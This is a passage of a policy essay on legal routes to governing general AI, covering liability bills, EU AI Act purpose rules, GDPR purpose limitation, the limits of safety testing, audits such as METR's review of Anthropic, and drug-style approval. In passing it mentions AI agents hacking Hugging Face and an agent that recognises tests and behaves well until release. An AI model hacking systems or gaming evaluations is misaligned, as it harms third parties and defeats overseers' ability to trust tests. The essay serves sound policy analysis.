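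Existing law may have a gap, however. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a human, and that "no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

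Congress has several proposals before it, none of which is law:

| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | Must the victim prove fault or a defect? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers, for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Apparently not |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, for harm to third parties by AI agents | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators, for hacking by AI agents | Yes; developers must have failed to set reasonable limits |
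| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and businesses that substantially modify or misuse a system | Yes, unless the developer broke an express promise |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three serious bills on advanced AI, ahead of the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Besides its liability clause, the bill would set federal safety standards and let the government block dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers, and promises that states could adopt stronger rules. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The phrase "unintended actions" fits a rogue agent well, but it would probably not cover a model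 that did exactly what a criminal asked.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is closest to Aguirre on fault. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue and would hold developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Graham (2026) explains in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is narrower but adds criminal liability.

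The 2025 AI LEAD Act mostly adapts ordinary product liability. It allows claims for negligent design, failure to warn, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. The Senate Judiciary Committee summary says that it prescribes no particular steps for developers and leaves them free to innovate, so its supporters do not see it as a way to stop AGI. A March 2026 Senate draft combines similar claims with limits on state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies, which is a fault-based standard.

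US states have been cautious since 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the main state bills that followed dropped liability and focused on transparency. The Future of Life Institute is trying to reverse this with its model bills. One would apply the strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities to companies that develop and release the most powerful systems, if those systems cause a catastrophe. Another would declare leading models to be products and their developers manufacturers, with joint and several liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The first bill is closer to Aguirre's plan, but it applies the strictest rule only to catastrophes, which are the harms companies are least able to pay for.

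The European Union has made more progress with product liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put its revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable without proof of fault for deaths, injuries, damage to private property and loss of personal data. The victim must normally prove a defect and its link to the harm. If technical complexity makes this too difficult, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume the defect or the link. In most countries a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence might suit makers of general models, whose systems often develop abilities that no one foresaw.

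A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law. For instance, it would have let courts presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims without a product claim still depend on national laws, which differ between member states.

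### Court orders and Aguirre's own doubts

Under Aguirre's regime, a judge could issue an injunction to halt a system's training or operation before it causes harm, whereas damages come afterwards. American judges rarely grant injunctions over dangers that have not yet appeared. In 2008 two men asked a federal court to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court agreed, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle them to sue.

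There is much better evidence that AI is dangerous than there was for the collider, but someone who sued to stop a training run would face the same kind of objection. Aguirre therefore wants the statute to define when a judge may intervene. If it let a public official sue and defined precisely which systems were too dangerous, an injunction could work as a prohibition. The judge would then do much the same job as a licensing agency, but with less technical help and usually less time.

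Aguirre expects strict liability to be a temporary measure. He writes that liability is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks from a new technology, and that AI will need regulators with real powers, as aviation and medicine do. He proposes starting with liability because he thinks it would be quicker than regulation. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect, whereas a legislature could declare the most dangerous systems abnormally dangerous without first writing detailed technical standards. Companies that complied with later regulations would be exempt from strict liability.

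Twenty-one months after Aguirre published his plan, Congress has passed none of the liability bills. The safe harbours would also take time to set up. All except the one for compute need an agency or accredited auditors to approve safety cases, and somebody has to write standards for what counts as weak, narrow or passive. Until then, a company with a large but harmless specialised model could not reliably show that it was exempt.

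## Rules that tie a system to its intended purpose

A developer seeking Aguirre's exemption for narrow systems would have to show what its system is for. Ethics critics expect this of every system, mainly for an engineering reason. In an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres accept that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard methods, but argue that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

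If they are right, a law that insisted on a defined purpose might rule out AGI without mentioning compute at all.

### Whether anyone can test a general system

The argument has four steps:

1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers need to know what people will use it for and in what conditions.
2. A system meant for any task has no defined uses or conditions.
3. So nobody can design tests that would show it to be safe.
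4. Engineers should not build a system that nobody can show to be safe.

The first step has good support in established practice. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows from self-driving cars the idea of an "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow, so a test means little until someone has specified the conditions. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

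Khlaaf turns this into a procedure. The assessor chooses one application, such as health care, and works through the people involved, the parts of the system that could cause harm, the groups that could suffer it and the assets at stake. The assessor scores each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity. The developer then makes changes to reduce the worst scores, and the assessor recalculates them. Khlaaf's basic list has 17 fields of application, 8 kinds of people and 19 protected characteristics, such as age and disability. That makes 152 combinations to consider for one application and 2,584 for all of them, before the assessor looks at the system's parts. For this reason, Khlaaf considers the risks of general models "intractable" to evaluate.

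Makers of safety tests have reached a similar view. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an industry test for chatbots, states that the test does not measure a model's safety "in general", because a model's safety requirements depend on who uses it and where.

The third step is weaker, because evaluators can learn about a general model without listing its uses. They mostly test for particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a pathogen. If experts try hard to get a model to do one of these things and it can't, the model is safe in that respect whatever people use it for. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that developers could more easily make a safety case for general systems with limited capabilities.

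Developers lose this way out as models improve. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a developer of a leading model can hardly argue that its model is unable to hack. It has to argue that the model won't hack or that safeguards will stop it, and whether that is true again depends on who is using the model and how.

Developers can also study a sample of real use. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen conversations and find no serious failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A million clean conversations would put the rate below about three in a million, which still allows up to about 3,000 serious failures a day in a service that handles a billion conversations daily. The estimate covers only how people used the system during the sampling period, and someone planning an attack will use it in unusual ways. Sampling also comes too late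 for the worst dangers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats severe risks separately because society cannot wait to see them happen before deciding how to prevent them.

Some safety advocates have made an argument close to that of Gebru and Torres. Writing in *Science* in 2024, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio called for rules on AI systems that nobody can safely test. They were mainly concerned with capable agents that plan far ahead. Such an agent might recognise a test and behave well until its release, and a test realistic enough to fool it could itself be dangerous. For them the problem is the agent's capability, and a clear purpose would not solve it. An agent built only to make money on the stock market would have a clear purpose but could still pose this problem.

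A defined purpose doesn't guarantee a good test either. *Safe AI* (2022) argues that traditional safety engineering assumes predictable behaviour and well-defined operating conditions, and that AI systems in general break these assumptions, since people often use AI because they cannot describe the conditions in advance. Khlaaf similarly argues that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier, a very narrow system, which misses cancers on darker skin because its training images did not represent them properly. Still, testers of a system with such a narrow purpose at least know which patients to look for.

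Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because safety is a property of a whole system of people, procedures and machines, not of a model alone. A very accurate facial-recognition model can do great harm if a government uses it to persecute people. But the same reasoning also helps defenders of general models, because an unreliable model might be safe inside a well-designed system. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, and flying is safe anyway because pilots receive new measurements and train for surprises. Dobbe therefore recommends that people use simpler models in many safety-critical settings, which is a more modest measure than a ban.

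The argument that general AI is unsafe by design because nobody can test it for every possible use is most persuasive for systems that are also autonomous. Nobody can test a laptop or a programming language for every possible use either, and few people would call them unsafe by design. But a laptop runs programs that someone else wrote and can test. The more steps a system chooses for itself, the less people can check beforehand.

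Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can honestly certify a general system as safe for everything, but it may still be possible to show that it is safe enough for one stated job. Khlaaf would assess a general model separately for each intended use, and calls it unproductive to insist on testing it for every conceivable task first. European law also takes roughly this use-by-use approach.

### Duties that follow the declared purpose

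Article 3(12) of the EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Regulators look for the purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents.

The purpose largely determines whether the system counts as "high-risk". It does if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to check the product. It also does if its intended use is on a list in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas:

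- biometric identification and related uses
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services such as credit
- policing
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

Some minor tasks in these areas are exempt. The same language model could be high-risk in a program that ranks job applicants and almost unregulated in one that suggests recipes.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, would make it difficult for a company to avoid the list of high-risk uses by never mentioning them. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything, the Commission would treat its intended purpose as including high-risk uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable, unless the provider consistently limits the system's use or excludes those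 uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising contradicted it. For example, a company that sold a chatbot as an assistant "for all your work", and showed it sorting CVs, would have a high-risk system even if the terms forbade recruitment.

This is the most demanding part of the scheme for a maker of general systems, but the company can lawfully respond in either of two ways. It can clearly exclude the listed uses in all its materials, which leaves the model just as capable, or it can accept high-risk status and the duties that follow. A provider that chooses high-risk status must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, design the system for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. It must confirm that it has met these requirements before it sells the system.

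None of this forbids general AI. The Act's prohibitions are in a different article, and none of the nine listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page covers building or selling a system that can do everything. The nine include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and, from December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

Two of the duties could restrict general systems most. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively and stop it. This requirement would be hard to meet in recruitment or policing with a system that did whole jobs without supervision, and easier to meet with something like Aguirre's Tool AI. Providers must also test the system against its intended purpose. A regulator who agreed with Gebru and Torres might decide that a system intended for everything can never pass, so the provider could not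 lawfully sell it for the listed uses. That seems unlikely, since providers assess their own compliance for most of those uses.

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that the provider has too much control over the classification, since it might claim a harmless purpose to stay off the list. They would have a supervisory authority judge the purpose from the system's possible uses. Paragraph 12 partly meets this objection, because regulators would compare the provider's statements with its marketing and with what the system can do. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also point out that classification normally happens when a system goes on sale or into use, so a provider can finish training a system before it is classified.

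A customer who changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties. If a hospital buys a general writing assistant and starts using it to decide which patients qualify for a public benefit, the hospital may have to meet the requirements itself. This closes a gap in responsibility, but the Act still allows the new use if someone does the paperwork and manages the risk.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. One reason for the delay was late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026,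 the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

The guidelines also appear unfinished. Their consultation closed on 23 June 2026, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* still described them as a draft in September. No report of a final version had appeared by early December. The Commission could soften paragraph 12 before adopting them, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

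### Separate duties for general-purpose models

After ChatGPT's release, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to the draft Act. Duties under that chapter depend on what a model can do, and the provider doesn't need to choose a purpose. A "model" is the trained network, and a "system" is a product built around it. ChatGPT is a system, and separate rules apply to the GPT model inside it.

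Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents, inform the companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Some open models are exempt from part of this. If a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training is complete, but it does not have to wait for permission.

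A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on these duties. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, for example, that providers must make particular people responsible for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for giving assurance that the company is controlling them. A company can meet these requirements even if its model's only purpose is to be general.

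These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and, where necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The power to require restriction or withdrawal could keep a dangerous AGI off the European market, but the Commission would need a reason to think that the particular model was dangerous or broke the rules, because generality alone is lawful.

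### Forbidding use beyond the purpose

Stricter purpose rules forbid new uses altogether instead of attaching duties to them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a limited rule of this kind. An organisation must say why it is collecting personal data and may not reuse the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. The philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier want to extend this principle to trained models.

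In one hypothetical case, psychiatric patients agree to share recordings of their voices and their anonymised medical records with a research group at a public hospital because they want to improve psychiatric care. The group uses the data to train a model that predicts depression and anxiety from speech.

An insurance company could then buy the model and run it on recordings of people who phone to ask for a policy, or obtain the anonymised recordings and records and train its own model. The GDPR would not normally stop either transfer, because it does not cover anonymous data, and a carefully trained model may contain no personal data. The GDPR would apply when the insurer analysed a particular caller, but the caller may have to consent to the analysis to get insurance at all.

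Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a rule for each route:

- For models, a developer may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected its training data.
- For training datasets, a developer may train a model on a dataset only if it can prove why the data were originally collected, and if both the training and the use of the model follow those purposes.

The first rule would stop the insurer from using the hospital's model, and the second would stop it from training its own. The second rule puts the burden of proof on whoever trains the model, so they could not use a dataset of unknown origin. The rules would also protect people who never gave the hospital any data. A model trained on a few hundred patients can reveal something about anyone whose voice the insurer records, so the patients' consent is not enough to make its use acceptable.

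Enforcement would require anyone who trained or reused a model to check the purpose of the data and assess how others might misuse the result. If high-risk uses were possible, the developer would register the model in a public database. A supervisory authority would decide whether the developer could publish the weights. It could instead require the developer to keep the model on its own computers and give access only for suitable purposes.

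Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's plan would not abolish general models. They expect "exceptionally large" models to go through registration, which makes sense only if developers may build them. They say the rule would let developers publish models freely in many cases, and would govern what people did with them. In a January 2024 version of the paper, they objected that the AI Act's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold reduced a complicated social judgement to one number and missed harmful smaller models. They would also exempt research projects from the Act's duties, and would register a research model and limit its purpose only after training. That may suit a hospital, but it would come too late to stop anyone from training AGI.

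Their definitions could nevertheless be much more restrictive than they seem to intend.

### A model trained on web text

Suppose a company trains a language model on a billion web pages. One page is a recipe, another advertises bicycles, and a third is a forum where people discuss the death of a parent. Nobody wrote these pages to train an AI system, and their only common purpose is to communicate something.

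If the purposes of the people who published the pages count, the model may do only what all of them allow:

permitted uses = *P*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *P*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here *P*<sub>1</sub> is the set of uses that fit the purpose of the first page, and so on, and ∩ means the uses that two sets have in common. Adding a page can shrink the result but never enlarge it. A recipe and a post on a bereavement forum probably have no uses in common. On this reading, nobody could lawfully train a general model on the open web.

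The strict rule would apply regardless of how much compute a developer used. It would bar today's largest models and also GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on about eight million web pages, using thousands of times less compute than it later used for GPT-4. Unlike compute caps, the rule would stay effective as algorithms improved, because a developer who found a way to train with a tenth of the compute would still have no right to the data. Applied to existing models, it would require most of the industry to withdraw its products.

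The strict rule would still allow some specialised systems. Future of Life Institute (2025) gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. Scientists collected its main training data, a public archive of known protein structures, to study proteins, and the model is used for the same purpose. But the rule would also bar many harmless programs, such as a spelling checker trained on web pages, because it separates systems by the history of their data, which is only loosely related to how general they are.

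The rule could instead go by the purpose of the company that copies the pages. The company can then announce that it is collecting text to build a general assistant. The model's purpose would match the purpose of the data, so the rule would prohibit nothing.

| What counts as the purpose | Effect on a general model trained on web text |
| --- | --- |
| The purposes of the people who published each page | Unlawful at any level of compute |
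| "General assistance", stated by the company that copied the pages | Lawful for almost every use |
| A list of functions, stated by the company | Lawful for the functions on the list |

A list of functions is a possible compromise, but the regulator would have to decide how long it could be. A list containing only translation and summaries would limit a model, but one that also included answering questions, writing software, planning and using other programs would cover most of what a general agent does.

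Even the strict rule leaves a route to AGI. A company could pay people to write text and solve problems for the stated purpose of training general models, as AI companies already do on a smaller scale. It could also add works whose owners have agreed to that use. Output from existing models would not help, because a serious rule would count it as derived from the web pages those models learned from. Nobody knows whether purpose-made data would be enough for a leading model. Replacing much of humanity's good writing would be expensive, so the rule might delay AGI for years, but a very rich company could eventually get around it.

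### Data-protection law in practice

The GDPR gives some idea of which reading regulators would choose, and its wording is strict enough to cause trouble for general models. Article 5(1)(b) requires purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate. In *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz (2026) doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose. They argue that training, validating and using a model are legally separate stages, and that the purpose can change at each. For instance, a shop that collects addresses to deliver parcels has a new purpose when it uses them to train a program that predicts what people will buy.

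Article 6(4) still allows data to be reused for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context, the kind of data, the consequences for people and any safeguards. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the principle "rather toothless", partly because the organisation that wants to reuse the data assesses compatibility itself.

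Regulators have mostly looked for ways to let companies train general models. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepted that a developer can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of people's consent, if the training is necessary and does not override their rights. The Board left the compatibility of purposes out of its analysis. But it said that regulators may order a company to delete a model that it developed with unlawfully processed data.

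The French regulator, CNIL, addresses the purpose of a general model more directly. It accepts that a developer may not know every eventual use, so the developer can meet the requirement by stating the type of model and its foreseeable functions, such as a large language model that answers questions, writes text and translates. This is the compromise in the table, and CNIL's version allows a very general model. Britain's regulator treats developing a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, so a company needs to justify each, but it can do so.

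The few attempts to stop training or use have caused only brief pauses. At the end of March 2023 the Italian regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for using the data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about a month, then restored it after adding privacy notices, a way to object and age checks. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts, after a request from the Irish regulator. Meta went ahead in May 2025, and a court in Cologne refused to stop it. Both companies changed how they treated people's data but kept their models general.

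The GDPR would become a still weaker obstacle to general AI if legislators adopted the amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025. These state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards. They would tolerate some sensitive data left in training sets after a developer had tried to remove it. They would also let organisations reuse data for scientific research, defined broadly enough to allow commercial aims, without applying the compatibility test. The amendments are in a separate bill from the one that postponed the high-risk rules.

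The GDPR also covers only personal data. Its purpose rule would not apply to a developer that could reliably remove information about identifiable people from its training set, even if everything else on the web remained. The GDPR is the law that comes closest to forbidding new uses, but it protects individuals' information and does little to restrict what a model can do.

### Unintended generality and general systems built from parts

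A purpose rule depends on what a developer meant to build, but general ability can appear without anyone intending it. In 2022 Aman Madaan and colleagues found that Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, did better than ordinary language models on some tests of common-sense reasoning that had nothing to do with programming. Codex had begun as a general language model, so the result doesn't show a purely narrow system becoming general. Still, a company could honestly declare that it was building a programming assistant and end up with a system that could do much of what people do on a computer.

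A rule that considered only the company's statements would then protect it as long as it was honest. The Commission's draft guidelines are somewhat better here because they also cover the uses that a system's abilities make feasible, and Aguirre's exemption also depends on more than a developer's claims. But to be sure that a model was narrow, an inspector would have to show that it couldn't do other things, and nobody can list all the other things to test. Gebru and Torres identify the same problem in testing general systems.

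A company could also assemble a general system from parts that each have an acceptable purpose. One model might write software, another search the web, a third read images and a fourth plan projects, and each could pass its own tests and stay within its stated use. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which many specialised AI services together provide general abilities. Drexler thought this could be safer than a single general agent. That view is reasonable if people decide how to combine the services, but less reassuring if software decides.

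Testing each part of a system separately would not show that the whole system was safe. An agent with 20 tools can use them in 3.2 million different five-step sequences (20<sup>5</sup>), without counting differences in the inputs to each tool. Dobbe argues more generally that accidents can arise from the way reliable parts interact.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's draft guidelines cover connected systems and agents that coordinate their actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A company could not avoid the duties for recruitment software by having one agent read CVs, another score them and a third write the rejection letters. The combined system would still be lawful if the provider met those duties. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule might not cover the system at all, provided that each model did the kind of work its data was collected for.

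The assembly needs something to decide which tool to use next and what to do when a step fails. In today's agents this is usually a general language model, so a regulator could concentrate on that component and mostly leave the tools alone. This would work as long as coordinating many specialized tools required a general model. If developers learned to coordinate them with a small planning program trained only on records of completed projects, every part of the system would have a defined purpose, but the system as a whole could still do almost anything.

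## Audits and approval before release

The EU lets most providers of high-risk systems judge their own compliance. Ethics critics and safety advocates both distrust such arrangements, and both want someone outside the company to do the checking. An outside audit needs four things:

- A standard. The auditor has to know what counts as failure. Nobody can audit whether a hiring program is "fair" until someone has defined fairness in terms that an auditor can measure.
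- Access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only question a model and read its answers miss too much. They would also let auditors examine the weights, the training records and the developer's internal documents.
- An independent auditor. An auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient.
- A consequence. If the system fails, someone must be able to fine the company, order changes or stop the system.

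Many AI audits end with a published report, and customers, journalists and courts then decide what to do about it. The report can provide evidence for a lawsuit or a later ban, but it cannot stop a system by itself. An approval regime can, because it forbids the developer from selling the system, or sometimes even training it, until it passes.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a law on hiring software, Local Law 144, that relies on publication. An employer that uses software to score or rank applicants must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor mainly calculates one number for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

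impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a program selects 40 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. US employment regulators have long treated any ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the program. A rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination suit.

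In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people working under the law and found that it also didn't clearly define who counts as an independent auditor.

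New York's State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department waited for complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls were misdirected. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies.

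Better enforcement would help job applicants but would not limit general AI. An employer that ranks CVs with a general chatbot needs an audit of the ranking, but the result does not affect whether anyone may build or sell the chatbot.

### METR's audit of Anthropic

Developers write most of the standards for the leading general models. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that automation, rather than something like extra compute, plausibly explains the difference.

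From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, unusually deep access to investigate its progress. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff and interviewed employees about fifteen times. METR's own description of the access, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists data on each stage of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

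Anthropic could limit METR's assessment by refusing individual requests, and midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. It could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

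METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a combined score from many tests, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

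METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, which said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version added that a factor above two seemed plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said the company might already have crossed its threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the later evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

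METR's work was useful because outsiders would otherwise have known only Anthropic's more reassuring version. METR took no payment, but its independence still had a weak point, because Anthropic decides whether to let it back in. METR itself pointed out that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. The terms were still better than those for an earlier review of another part of the August report, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication altogether, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess.

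### What followed from the audit

METR published on 5 November. Anthropic released its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November and told investors the following day that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner explains that, under the policy, the company now plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to taking those alone.

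On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next leading model from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). METR's findings may have influenced these decisions, but no law required them, and Anthropic can reverse them at any time.

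A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

An earlier case shows how mild the consequences of a bad review can be for a company. In May METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic's evidence did not support the conclusion. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence indicated that the model could not do the research. The expected remedy was a revised report. A regulator with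 the power to approve models could have kept the model off the market until Anthropic produced a better argument.

### Approval on the model of drugs

The AI Now Institute examined the power to approve products before release in its 2024 report *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The institute found that the FDA has the most leverage before a product reaches the market, when the company needs its approval. The institute also valued the FDA's power to make companies produce information. Much of what doctors know about a drug comes from trials that its maker would not otherwise have paid for.

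A drug company needs the FDA's agreement at two points. Before it first gives a new drug to people, it submits its laboratory results and trial plan, and the FDA has 30 days to block the trials. After the trials, the company must show that the drug is safe and effective (the effectiveness requirement dates from 1962). If the evidence is inconclusive, the company may not sell the drug.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is with advanced AI. METR noted that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. With such evidence, a regulator would have to block the model if the developer must prove it safe, but allow it if the government must prove it dangerous.

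"Effective" is harder to apply to AI. The FDA considers a drug effective if it does what its label claims when people use it as directed. A general model has no single use, so lawmakers would have to choose another definition, and each of the obvious ones has problems.

The developer could prove that the model works for every use it advertises. This would suit the ethics critics, since it would make companies say what their products are for. But a company could seek approval for one easy use and let customers find others. Doctors already prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such uses made up about a fifth of US prescriptions for common drugs. Customers don't need a prescription to use a language model, so the share of unapproved use would probably be much higher.

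Alternatively, the model could pass a broad set of tests. Leading models would do so easily, and their average score would be a poor measure of how well they did any particular job.

The regulator could also compare the model's total benefits with its total risks. The FDA does something similar when it approves a toxic cancer drug, but the patient who suffers the side effects is also the one the drug may save. With general AI, a programmer benefits from a better assistant, while people who never use it share the risk of a cyberattack or an engineered disease. How much risk the public should accept for the programmer's sake is a political choice that evidence about the model cannot settle, so a technical agency would need instructions from the legislature.

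### Aguirre's tiers

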